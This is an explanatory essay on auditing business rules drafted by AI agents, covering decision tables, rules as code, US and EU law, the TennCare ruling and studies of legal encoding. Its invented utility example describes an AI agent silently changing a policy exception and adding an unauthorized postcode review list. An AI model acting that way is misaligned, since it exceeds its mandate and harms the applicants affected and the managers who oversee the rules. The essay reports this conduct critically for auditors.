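# Auditing business rules that AI agents write and execute inside organizations

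## What business rules are and what changes when an AI agent writes them

A business rule is an explicit condition and outcome that software applies to cases, such as "deny if debt is over $500". Banks, shops, employers and public agencies use business rules for questions that come up thousands of times in nearly the same form, such as who gets a loan or a refund, which card payments go through, and which benefit claims a person should review. Programmers used to write most of these rules, working from a law or policy that somebody else had drafted. AI agents now write some of them. An audit has to establish whether the agents' rules carry out the policy behind them, whether they contain conditions that nobody with authority chose, and whether they treat people in ways the law forbids.

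### From a policy to a decision

A source policy is the law, regulation or internal document that business rules exist to carry out. An online shop's returns page is a simple example. Suppose it promises a refund on anything returned within 30 days, except sale items. "Refuse if the item was on sale" is one business rule, and all the rules that together decide whether to give a refund form a rule set. If the programmer counts the 30 days from the order but the shop's managers meant 30 days from delivery, the shop has a translation error, which is a difference in meaning between the source policy and the rules.

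People often write a rule set as a decision table, in which each row is a rule and the columns hold the conditions and the outcome. *DMN-Guided Prompting* (Abedi and Jalali, 2025) gives an invented loan example in Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a standard for such tables from the Object Management Group, an industry body.

| Row | Salary | Credit score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 50,000 | 700 or more | approve |
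| 2 | over 50,000 | 650 to just under 700 | manual review |
| 3 | any | any | decline |

Anyone who can read a spreadsheet can follow this table, which is the main attraction of the format. However, row 3 matches every applicant, including those with excellent scores, so the table gives sensible answers only if the software starts at the top and stops at the first match. Abedi and Jalali read it that way, but their table's header has the setting "Unique", which in DMN means that no case may match more than one row. Software that applied this setting would find two matching rows for every good applicant and could stop with an error.

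The software that does this matching is a rules engine. It keeps the rules separate from the rest of the program and applies them to each case as it arrives. Stripe's *Reduce fraud without adding unnecessary friction at checkout* describes an everyday example, in which Stripe merchants can set rules that allow a card purchase, block it or hold it for review. An engine has no access to what the policy's drafters intended. As *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) points out, engines run formal rules at scale, but only after experts have turned the policy text into logic.

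When the text is a law, governments sometimes do that conversion in public. Rules as code is the practice of publishing or rewriting laws and policies in a form that computers can execute. The OECD's *Cracking the code*, a 2020 working paper, proposed that governments issue an official version of their rules for machines to use. OpenFisca, a free platform that the French government developed in 2011, is a working example. French members of parliament can simulate possible reforms with a tool that runs on it, according to the Digital Government Hub.

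The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) describes a stricter variant of this idea, "Law as Code", in which the state authorizes the encoded version but the legal text stays binding. That ranking is the useful part for an auditor, because it means the code is wrong whenever it differs from the statute. The OECD also wants matters of interpretation and discretion to remain visible, so that nobody turns them into fixed rules unnoticed. It also claims that shared code would eliminate the gap between legal text and practice, which seems too strong. Today each agency and vendor makes its own translation, and a single official one would certainly reduce the number of places where a mistake can enter. But somebody would still have to translate the law, and everyone who used that translation would inherit its mistakes.

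An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to take steps on its own, such as reading documents, writing code and running it. A manager at the shop might tell an agent to put the new returns policy into the order system. The agent would open the policy, draft the rules, test them on a few old orders and install them, perhaps without anyone reading them first.

### Judging each case, or writing the rule once

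A language model can either judge each case individually, as a clerk would, or write a rule that ordinary software then applies to every case without further involvement from the model.

An agent from the American company Promise mostly works like the clerk. *Inside the AI agent that gets benefits to people faster*, by Rachapudi and Knospe, describes how it reviews applications for help with household energy bills. The model reads the income documents and applies the program's rules, fixed code does the arithmetic and looks up the income thresholds, and human reviewers check the results or take over the hard cases. The company reports that the agent sped up the handling of nearly 14,000 applicants in its first month. The agent interprets the program's rules again for each household but does not write them.

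*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies the other arrangement, in which a model generates code once and the code then runs on its own. Its worked example is an insurer's decision on whether to pay for a GLP-1 drug, which treats diabetes and obesity. The rule approves patients who either have type 2 diabetes or have a body mass index of 30 or more and have already had another required treatment fail. It denies everyone else. A model still extracts the facts from the patient's chart, but only the code applies the rule to them.

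Because the rule is written down, people can examine it before it affects a patient. In the GLP-1 example, the written specification calls for a check that body mass index is between 10 and 100. The program printed beneath it instead checks that A1C, a measure of blood sugar, is between 3 and 20, and sends the case to a person if it is not. The body-mass check may be in the extraction step, whose code the paper omits, and an extra safety check does little harm. Still, a reader can spot the mismatch in a minute by comparing the two texts, and there is no comparable text to examine when a model evaluates each chart afresh.

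Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, make a similar case from venture capital. Earlier systems put each screening question, such as whether a founder had grown a company past 200 employees, to a model once for every founder, and the answer for the same founder could change between runs. Mahesh and colleagues had a model write the questions as short pieces of code instead, which then ran on all 4,500 founders in their data. One of the resulting rules picks out founders who attended one of the world's top 50 universities and have already sold a company or taken one public. An investor who thinks the university condition is snobbish can see it and strike it out. A model that judged founders one by one might lean the same way without any line of text to show for it. (These rules came from past successes and failures and not from a policy,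 so there is no source policy to hold them against.)

Trooskens and colleagues compared generated code with a model that handled each request directly, using 400 tasks that required turning a plain-language request into the correct software command. The generated code gave the same output for the same input every time. The model did so 95% of the time, even with its randomness setting at zero. This gives reason to question Rachapudi and Knospe's statement that their agent applies the rules the same way every time. Energy-aid applications are a different task, and Promise's figure might be better or worse than 95%, but the claim needs a measurement of consistency. Rachapudi and Knospe instead report precision, which was above 96%, compared with about 90% for human reviewers.

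Code that applies a rule consistently will also repeat any misreading of the policy that the model made while drafting the rule. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) argues that when a model produces code instead of results, an analyst can read, test and correct it, and that validated code runs without hallucinations, so any error is a programming error that someone can find and fix. This is right about how the code runs, but less reassuring about how the model writes it. In the trial by Trooskens and colleagues, all 400 generated programs passed the syntax and execution checks, but 16 gave wrong answers, which were caught by comparing them with answers already known to be correct. Without that comparison, Trooskens and colleagues write, the programs would have run without error and returned wrong values, as "silent failures invisible to operators". A benefits office with a new regulation has no benchmark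 to supply the correct answers, so it has to work them out itself.

Some invented numbers make the difference in the pattern of errors easier to see. Say a utility receives 10,000 applications a month. A model that judges each one and slips at random in 1% of cases will get 100 wrong, scattered over all sorts of households, and a family that applies again will probably get the right answer. Now say a rule misreads one condition that affects 1% of households. That also makes 100 wrong decisions, but they fall on the same kind of household every month, and applying again is useless. Nor will two neighbours in identical circumstances compare letters and notice that they got different answers, which is one of the ways in which a clerk's mistakes come to light. Against this, one correction repairs the rule for everyone, and the utility can rerun its old cases to find the people it wronged. (The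 contrast is one of degree. A model that judges case by case can also misunderstand a policy in the same way nearly every time.)

In *I, Rulebot*, a sponsored article about his company's products, Patrick Gormley of the technology services company Kyndryl offers a common defence of automation. He argues that people can be more fallible than machines, and that a reviewer at five on a Friday may skip over parts of an application. This is a fair point about error rates, but a tired reviewer's mistakes are limited to a few files, while a bad rule stays in use.

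Cost will still push organizations towards written rules. In the trial by Trooskens and colleagues, generating the code took 9,600 tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for. Calling the model directly took 552 tokens per case, so the code used fewer tokens overall after about 17 cases. They estimate that processing a million cases a month would cost $555 with the code and $22,000 with the model. The savings shrink when the input is messy and the code needs a model to read it. On 5,680 scanned invoices, code without a model got only about 20% of the key fields right, while code that called a model to read each field got 80%. Many real systems will therefore use a model to read the input and a rule to make the decision, as in the insurance example. Auditors will have to check both the facts the model extracts and the rule applied to them.

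### Where AI writes the rules today

Reports about "AI" or "algorithms" in public services and business often leave it unclear who wrote the rule, but in a few the writer is clearly AI. *I, Rulebot* reports that an unnamed Middle Eastern government commissioned Kyndryl in 2025 to automate business trade licences, and that Kyndryl's AI tool turned the written policy into a decision tree of more than 60 steps. In Kyndryl's method, a person reviews and approves such a workflow before use. Stripe offers merchants an AI assistant that turns a plain-language request into a rule to allow, block or review payments. Ravelin, which sells fraud prevention, has a similar feature and tells customers to read the generated conditions carefully before continuing. Both products are closer to drafting aids than to agents that work from a policy manual unsupervised. Amazon also translates plain English into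 formal rules about what other AI agents may do.

PolicyEngine, which builds open-source models of taxes and benefits, goes further towards full automation. A user types one command with the name of a program, such as Idaho's energy assistance, and a team of agents encodes it. One agent collects the official sources, another writes the tests, and a third writes the rules without contact with the tester. The rules are used in policy simulations, though, and there is no sign that they are used to decide anyone's claim. The Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* covers AI-written eligibility code for American food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, but it reports on four experiments rather than a system in use.

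Some of the best-known harms come from automated rules with no evidence of an AI author. In Arkansas, an algorithm that set hours of home care under Medicaid cut the hours of thousands of residents, according to the lawyer who successfully sued the state. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that he found officials had not projected how large the cuts would be. In the private sector, the Federation of American Scientists' *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* describes a lawsuit in which hospital workers alleged that their employer's payroll software automatically deducted meal breaks, including breaks they had missed. Such cases are evidence of what a rule can do once software applies it to everyone, but they don't show how often AI agents write bad rules.

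### A utility's hardship plan

A small invented case makes the problems of AI-written rules easier to follow. A utility offers a hardship plan, which lets customers who struggle with their bills pay on easier terms. Its source policy has three parts:

- A household qualifies if its monthly income is $3,000 or less.
- A household that owes more than $500 does not qualify, unless a member is disabled.
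- A household loses that exception after two defaults on earlier plans, a default being a failure to keep up the agreed payments.

The utility gives this policy to an AI agent and asks it to set up the decision in the utility's rules engine. The agent writes five rules:

1. Approve if income is under $3,000 and debt is at most $500.
2. Approve if income is under $3,000, debt is over $500, a member is disabled and there is no earlier default.
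3. Deny if debt is over $500.
4. Deny if income is over $3,000.
5. Send approved households in listed postcodes to manual review.

A household with an income of $2,400 a month and a debt of $300 meets the conditions of rule 1 and gets the plan, unless its postcode is on the list, in which case a member of staff reviews the application first. A household with $3,400 a month and no debt meets the condition of rule 4, and the software turns it down.

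## What makes an automated rule unlawful or unauthorized

An auditor can object to a business rule on five grounds. The rule may contradict the law or policy behind it. It may treat people differently because of a protected characteristic (a trait, such as race, sex or disability, for which the law restricts different treatment). It may have an unjustified disparate impact, meaning that it leads to markedly worse outcomes for a protected group without mentioning that group. It may be in use although nobody with authority adopted it. Or the organization may apply it without giving people the notice, reasons or appeal they are entitled to. These standards range in legal force from the US Constitution down to a company's own procedures, and the disparate-impact standard has lost considerable force since 2025.

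### The five standards

The agent's rule 2 contradicts the utility's policy by withdrawing the disability exception after one default instead of two. Whether the rule also breaks the law depends on where the policy came from. If a state regulator ordered the utility to offer the plan, the rule violates that order. If the utility created the plan voluntarily, a customer might have a claim for breach of contract, or no claim at all. A benefits agency has much less freedom than a utility, because a statute and its regulations fix who qualifies.

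For different treatment, US law has a separate list of traits for each field. The Fair Housing Act covers race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin, as HUD (2026), the federal housing department, sets out in a proposed regulation. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which applies to programs that receive federal money, covers only race, color and national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act adds marital status, age and income from public assistance, but leaves out disability. A lender's rule that asks unmarried applicants for a longer work history is therefore illegal, while the same condition in another field might not be. An auditor has to know which statute governs the decision before calling a column in a decision table suspicious. (Rule 2 of the hardship plan also mentions a protected characteristic, but in favour of disabled people, which disability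 law often allows.)

Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* illustrates disparate impact with a job requirement to lift 100 pounds. The requirement excludes more women than men, and it is illegal unless the business needs it. The same rule could be lawful for a warehouse and unlawful for a call centre, so no one can tell whether it is lawful from its text alone.

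Rule 5 of the hardship plan sends approved households in listed postcodes to manual review. The policy contains nothing about postcodes. The agent may have found the list in an old fraud procedure or made it up, but either way no manager decided that these households should wait longer, so the rule is unauthorized even if the list is harmless. Postcodes are also a common proxy, an input that is not itself a protected characteristic but is closely associated with one.

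Courts can block a public body's automated rule if the body did not follow the legal procedure for adopting it. Arkansas courts stopped a state agency from using an algorithm that had cut home-care hours, because the agency had not given the public the notice that state law requires for a new rule. In a private company, the authority to make rules usually comes from an internal delegation of powers, so an unauthorized rule breaches the company's controls but does not necessarily break the law.

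The right to notice and reasons is strongest when the government takes away a benefit. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients timely notice of its reasons, and a hearing, before it stops their payments. US credit rules also require lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and the federal consumer-finance regulator does not accept "the algorithm" as one (Loring and Lee, 2025, *Mapping the Boundaries of Algorithmic Authority*).

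Explicit rules make it easy to print a reason for a decision, but the printed reason may be the wrong one. For example, a disabled household that owes $700 and has one earlier default fails rule 2 because of the default and is then rejected under rule 3. The letter gives the reason as "debt over $500". The household knows that disabled customers are exempt from the debt limit, so it appeals on that point and never learns that the default decided the case.

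### The Tennessee Medicaid ruling

In August 2024 the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found that TennCare, the state's Medicaid program for about 1.7 million people, had violated the Medicaid Act, the Constitution's guarantee of due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. In 2019 TennCare had switched to an eligibility system, built by the consulting firm Deloitte, that could approve or end coverage without human involvement. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) describes the system as relying on "a series of business rules converted into an algorithm", though there is no sign that AI wrote any of them.

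One plaintiff, Michael Hill, qualified for Medicaid in a category for people who became disabled before age 22 and later lost federal disability payments because they began to receive Social Security through a parent. The rule for this category excludes their Social Security income. When TennCare moved his records, the new system put him in a similar category, which excludes only certain cost-of-living increases. The system counted too much of his income, so it found him over the limit and began ending his coverage.

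The state argued that the system, TEDS, was designed to test every category, and that wrong results came from inaccurate data, workers' mistakes or other defects. The judge rejected this, writing that "TennCare cannot divorce itself from TEDS or its workers". TennCare had not properly loaded the markers for two disability-related categories until April 2023, so for some people the right rule existed but was never applied. An auditor who had compared only the text of the rules with the statute might have passed them.

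DiJuana Davis's case went wrong in a similar way. The conversion merged her family with another that had the same case number, and TennCare sent its letters to the wrong address. When no answer came, the system ended coverage for her and her five children. *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems Plagued by Errors* (KFF Health News, 2024) reports that the hospital cancelled two operations, one of them to prevent pregnancy. She regained coverage but became pregnant before she could rebook them, developed a life-threatening complication and gave birth prematurely. A rule that ends coverage when a household does not reply may be lawful, and here the system applied it as written.

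TennCare violated disability law because its system wrongly screened out people in disability-related categories and because the state, knowing this, took months to fix it. Its notices violated the Medicaid Act and due process. Federal regulations require a notice to cite the specific regulation behind a decision, but until December 2022 TennCare cited a 95-page collection of its rules, even though it had known of the requirement since 2019. TennCare also told people in each notice that it had used the facts it had to review them for its coverage groups. The judge called this untrue because the system could not reliably assess eligibility for some of those groups.

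TennCare also lost over its handling of appeals. Its written rules allowed late appeals for good cause, but under an unwritten policy it refused them to people who said they had never received a notice but offered no further proof. The judge held that due process does not require TennCare to have a good-cause rule, only to "fairly apply the policies it keeps". The ruling is useful to anyone auditing a public agency because an AI agent could add an undocumented condition that contradicts a published rule in the same way. It only partly supports the authority standard, because the judge objected to the conflict between the policies and did not ask who had been entitled to make them.

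The state won some points. The plaintiffs failed to show that the state must explain why a person does not fit each of more than 40 eligibility categories, or that its in-person help was inadequate. The judge also excluded the plaintiffs' expert on disability access, who had drawn no random sample of cases and had relied on material the plaintiffs selected. An auditor can use a few bad cases to prove that a rule produces errors, but not to establish how often. The ruling covers liability only. In September 2024 the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024) confirmed that the ruling was neither final nor appealable, and Grusin and Edwards write in *Case Explainer* (2024) that the judge told the parties to discuss remedies.

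Deloitte was not a defendant, probably because the plaintiffs wanted a court order to change how Tennessee runs Medicaid and did not ask for damages. The duties they relied on belong to the state, so they sued the official in charge of the program. A TennCare manager had the final say on the system's design and still decides on updates. Deloitte also considers the state responsible. One of its executives told KFF Health News, "They're not Deloitte systems." Deloitte may not own the systems, but the same manager said that TennCare and Deloitte jointly designed the rules for moving the data.

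An organization that lets an AI agent write its rules probably can't avoid responsibility for them by blaming the agent or its vendor, though it may recover money under its contract with the vendor. Colorado, for instance, obtained a $5 million credit from Deloitte after a state audit found errors in 67% of the notices it sampled.

### Disparate impact in the United States in December 2026

How far US law still forbids disparate impact depends on the field and on who brings the case. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision about hiring, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority (Executive Order 14281). Several agencies have since removed the doctrine from their regulations.

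| Field and statute | What federal agencies have done | What private plaintiffs can do |
|---|---|---|
| Employment: Title VII | The Justice Department has declared the existing guidelines unconstitutional | Sue under the statute |
| Housing: Fair Housing Act | HUD has proposed to remove its regulation | Sue, relying on a 2015 Supreme Court decision |
| Credit: Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The consumer-finance regulator removed the doctrine from July 21, 2026 | Sue, though courts may agree with the regulator |
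| Programs with federal money: Title VI | Four departments have removed the doctrine | Sue over intentional discrimination only |

Disparate-impact claims against employers survive because neither a president nor an agency can repeal the 1991 statute. In June 2026, the Justice Department argued that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) were unconstitutional because they made employers liable for unequal results regardless of likely intent. Its opinion would still allow claims, but Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) describes three limits. Any valid business purpose would justify a practice, and the plaintiff would have to identify the specific practice that caused the gap and name an equally effective alternative that causes a smaller one. The opinion does not bind courts, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes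 EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims remain.

If courts adopted these limits, explicit business rules would be easier to challenge than opaque models, because the specific practice would be a line in a table and either side could rerun old applications without it to see who would have got the job. The loose test for a business purpose would hurt plaintiffs much more, since an employer can think of some purpose for nearly any rule.

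In its 2015 *Inclusive Communities* decision, the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in housing. HUD proposed in January 2026 to delete its own disparate-impact regulation and leave the question to the courts. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) therefore advises housing providers to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects.

The law on credit is less settled. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does not cover disparate impact, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls it unclear whether courts will agree. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in May, arguing that the change contradicts fifty years of consistent interpretation (NFHA, 2026). According to Consumer Finance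 Monitor, the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments were scheduled from late September into December. A lender that stops testing its rules now is taking a risk, because borrowers generally have five years to sue.

The largest practical change is in programs that receive federal money, such as Medicaid. Private plaintiffs have been unable to bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI since a 2001 Supreme Court decision (HUD, 2026, second proposal, August). Only federal agencies could enforce the disparate-impact standard, through their own regulations. The Justice Department removed its disparate-impact provisions in December 2025. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department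 in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), published in October, covers the health department's version.

If a state's eligibility rule unintentionally cuts off far more Black than white Medicaid enrollees, no one can now challenge it under Title VI for that disparity alone. The disability findings against Tennessee would stand because they rest on a different statute.

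HUD defends these changes by arguing that an organization may not know of a disparity until it investigates, so the doctrine makes it pay for impact studies and pushes it to consider race. An audit of this kind does have to compare results by race, but a utility that finds its postcode list mostly delays Black households can drop the list for everybody, without treating any household differently because of its race.

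However, whether an employer can lawfully change a rule to make it fairer can depend on when it makes the change. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better, but said that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to all groups while designing it. Organizations therefore have good reason to examine a rule set before anyone's application depends on it.

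States can set their own discrimination rules. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict anti-discrimination rules for lenders. Texas has moved in the other direction. Its AI law, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate. A company that operates nationally therefore still has reason to measure disparate impact, regardless of what federal agencies enforce.

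### European law and the question of who wrote the rule

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right applies regardless of the technology, so it covers a rule like "deny if debt is over $500" as well as a neural network. The GDPR allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

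If the utility operated in Europe, a manager's approval of the whole rule set would not exempt its decisions from Article 22, because the article concerns the decision about a particular person, whose case the manager has never seen. Having a clerk confirm the software's recommendation might not help either. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. The disability exception is a further problem because Article 22 allows automated decisions based on health data only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest.

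The EU's AI Act is narrower because it applies only to AI systems. It defines these as machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". The agent that reads the hardship policy is clearly an AI system. It is much less clear whether the five rules count as an AI system once the agent has finished and an ordinary rules engine runs them.

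Recital 12 of the EU AI Act excludes systems based on rules defined "solely by natural persons", which favours including rules whose conditions a language model drafted. The recital also describes inference as including the ability to derive algorithms from inputs or data, which is a fair description of turning a policy into rules. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 consider both how a system was built and how it runs. If AI-drafted rules were exempt, a company could have a model write its hiring criteria as code, switch the model off and avoid the Act.

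The opposing argument is that the definition covers systems that infer, and a rules engine only executes. The five rules would give the same results if a clerk had typed them. A recital can help interpret a law but cannot extend it, and an exemption for human-written rules does not imply that everything else is covered. AI also now writes a large share of all software, so a test based on authorship would classify even payroll programs and lift controllers as AI systems.

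The point about mere execution would also exclude some machine learning, though, which the Act plainly covers. Once in use, a decision tree that a machine-learning program has fitted to past loans also only executes its rules. The fitted tree differs from the hardship plan because the program chose the tree's criteria, while the utility's managers chose most of the plan's.

This suggests a workable distinction, though the Act does not make it. A rule that restates a criterion from the policy, and that a responsible person has read and adopted, probably falls outside the Act. Similarly, a minister who signs a regulation is its author even if an assistant drafted it. A criterion that the agent supplied, such as the postcode list, looks much more like inference. So do the screening rules that a model derived from the careers of past startup founders in the study by Mahesh and colleagues. If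 an agent keeps rewriting the rules while they are in use, the whole arrangement would fall under the Act.

The answer matters most for decisions the Act classes as high-risk, which include hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for essential public benefits. The duties for these decisions were originally due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them. It would be safer for the utility to keep evidence of which person chose each condition.

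### State laws that cover plain rules

California's employment regulations on automated-decision systems, which took effect on October 1, 2025, avoid the European puzzle by defining their subject more broadly. They apply to any computational process that makes a decision about a job or helps a person make one, whether it uses AI, algorithms or other data-processing techniques. Even a spreadsheet is covered if it makes the decision. The regulations therefore cover a rule such as "Reject if not available on Saturdays", whoever wrote it, and that rule could exclude applicants who keep a Saturday Sabbath. As Loring and Lee note, the regulations do not require employers to test for bias, but testing is relevant to an employer's defence against a discrimination claim. Employers must also keep the systems' data for four years, so an auditor can examine it.

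California's privacy regulations cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making in matters such as lending, housing, education, jobs and health care. The regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses that already use such technology have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions. They must then tell people before using the technology on them, explain on request how it reached a decision, and in many cases let them opt out. The regulations count instalment payment plans as financial services, so a private utility's hardship plan may well be covered.

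New York City's law on hiring tools, which Loring and Lee date to July 2023, requires a yearly bias audit. The city's implementing rules limit the law to tools in which a computer at least partly picks the inputs or their weights to improve accuracy, so it doesn't cover a cut-off that a personnel manager chose. If an AI agent chose the cut-off, the employer faces much the same argument about authorship as under the European Act.

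## How law is distorted when people turn it into code

People were mistranslating law into software long before AI agents could write business rules. They dropped exceptions, added conditions that no legislature had passed, and chose between two readings of a sentence without telling anyone. Courts and researchers have examined many of these mistakes in detail, so auditors have a good idea of where to look in rules an AI agent has written.

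### From the British Nationality Act to Catala

In 1986 a group of computer scientists in London, including Marek Sergot and Robert Kowalski, published the British Nationality Act as a program in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. According to *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024), they wrote that resolving the Act's ambiguities had caused "little difficulty". A team that encoded British welfare law a year later did not treat accuracy as critical, which was reasonable for a demonstration but would not be for a program that a benefits office used.

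One part of the Act caused trouble because it treats a newborn found abandoned in Britain as a citizen unless someone shows otherwise. A new fact can therefore overturn a conclusion the program has already reached, whereas in ordinary logic a proven conclusion stays true when new facts are added. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) notes that general-purpose logic languages often fit legal reasoning poorly for reasons like this, and that researchers have responded by inventing new languages.

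Logic programs never caught on in the large organizations that run legal software. The French platform OpenFisca, begun in 2011, took the more practical approach of using Python, an ordinary programming language. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presented a language made specifically for statutes. It builds on the work of the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky, who pointed out that statutes usually state a general rule first and then make exceptions to it.

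The main example is Section 121 of the US tax code. People who sell their home pay no tax on the profit if they owned and lived in the home for at least two of the previous five years. The next paragraph of the statute caps the tax-free profit at $250,000. Later paragraphs raise the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, remove the exemption for anyone who used it in the past two years, and let a recent widow or widower keep the higher cap.

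An ordinary program often has to reverse this order and test for the special cases before applying the general rule. A lawyer checking the code must then search for the line that matches each paragraph. In Catala, the programmer pastes in a paragraph of the law and writes the matching code directly underneath. The $250,000 cap is a plain definition. The $500,000 cap comes further down, marked with the word "exception", which gives it priority whenever its conditions hold. If the programmer forgets that word, two caps apply to a qualifying couple and the program stops with an error.

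The utility's hardship policy has the same structure, with one more layer. The debt limit is the general rule, disability is an exception to it, and earlier defaults are an exception to that exception. The AI agent combined both exceptions in a single row, rule 2. No line in the rule set corresponds to the policy's sentence about defaults, so it is easier to overlook that the number of defaults has changed from two to one.

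Merigoux and colleagues used a proof-checking program to show that the core steps of turning Catala into runnable code preserve its meaning. Their proof does not cover whether the programmer understood the statute. They rely on a lawyer working alongside the programmer to check that, and they tested the idea on 18 French law students who had never programmed. The students read the code for the first paragraph of Section 121, in which the researchers had reversed a "less than or equal" sign. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says. Merigoux and colleagues call this very encouraging after two hours of training, and perhaps it is, especially as the students were reading foreign tax law. But only two of those seven had spotted the bug.

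The Catala language has since spread to more of French law. *DueList* (2026) takes test problems from Catala programs for family benefits, housing benefits and inheritance.

### Fifteen attempts at one bankruptcy provision

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) watched people translate law into code. They recruited 19 computer scientists, who were students or recent graduates with some industry experience, and six second- or third-year law students. Five computer scientists worked alone, eight worked in pairs, and six each worked with a law student, making 15 teams.

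Each team had up to five hours to build a small web tool that asks people about their debts and tells them whether a passage of the US Bankruptcy Code applies. Under that passage, bankruptcy does not cancel child support, alimony, student loans, or certain debts from fraud or theft. A court can still cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship".

Courts agree that these kinds of debt are independent, so a correct tool has to advise on each separately. "Undue hardship" is much less clear, and courts use two different tests for it.

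| What the tools did | Computer scientists only (9 teams) | With a law student (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| **Kinds of debt** | | |
| Correct and complete advice | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong or incomplete advice | 8 | 5 |
| **"Undue hardship"** | | |
| Left the exception out | 1 | 0 |
| Left users to interpret the phrase | 6 | 0 |
| Borrowed a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Substituted a stricter test | 0 | 5 |
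| Sent users to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

Several teams of computer scientists thought people could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. One participant said this "doesn't seem right. But that seems like what it's saying", and the team carried on. Others thought anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy. Their tools stopped after the child-support question, so users never learned about relief for student loans. The computer scientists had spent a median of seven minutes researching the law online, compared with 31 minutes for the law students.

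The mixed teams went wrong when the law students handed their work to the computer scientists. Several law students explained the law correctly in conversation, but their outlines and flowcharts did not cover people with more than one kind of debt. One flowchart ended once the user reported a fraud debt. The computer scientists treated these documents as final, even when their partners tried to make corrections aloud. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. The exception was a team that built a correct tool after its law student asked how the program's files fitted together and then wrote the instructions in something close to code.

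Escher and colleagues conclude that adding a legal expert did not reduce errors, but their sample is too small to rule out a benefit. One of the six teams with a law student succeeded, compared with one of the nine without. The law students clearly helped teams recognize that "undue hardship" was ambiguous, which all six of their teams did and none of the other nine did.

But five of the six made the law harsher after noticing the problem. Most US courts ask, among other things, whether debtors could keep up a "minimal" standard of living while repaying the loan. The law students doubted that a computer could apply such a word, and many replaced it with the federal poverty line. One tool asked whether the user would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities. Judges have cancelled the loans of people above the poverty line, and they accept that a minimal standard of living includes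 a little recreation, such as a television or a pet. Six of the 15 tools were stricter than the courts, including the one whose programmer left out hardship altogether.

Escher and colleagues suggest that turning law into code may systematically make it less generous, and they call for research on this. Their evidence is mixed, since the imaginary student-loan loophole was a mistake in the debtor's favour. The code was harsher where people replaced a vague ground for relief with a precise test that was easy to compute. Replacing a vague ground for refusal in the same way could make a rule more lenient. For example, a programmer might reduce "acted in bad faith" to "has a fraud conviction".

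The participants did not notice the errors in their tools. Sixteen of the 19 computer scientists and four of the six law students were willing to put their tool on a public legal-advice website. Fifteen computer scientists, but no law students, would also have let court clerks record their tool's output as the official result of a case.

The participants were inexperienced and had only one afternoon, and Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to companies with large budgets and years of practice, such as the makers of the tax software TurboTax. But an organization that gives an AI agent a policy and installs the result the same day also skips most of what those companies do.

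### Three coders and the Copyright Act

Lawyers who can write code avoid the handover problem, but they may still disagree with each other. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) asked three legally trained research assistants to encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act in a language for legal rules. In the first week, the assistants worked alone on four exceptions that let people use a protected work for research, criticism, parody or news. At the start of the second week, they met for two hours to agree on key terms, then worked alone again.

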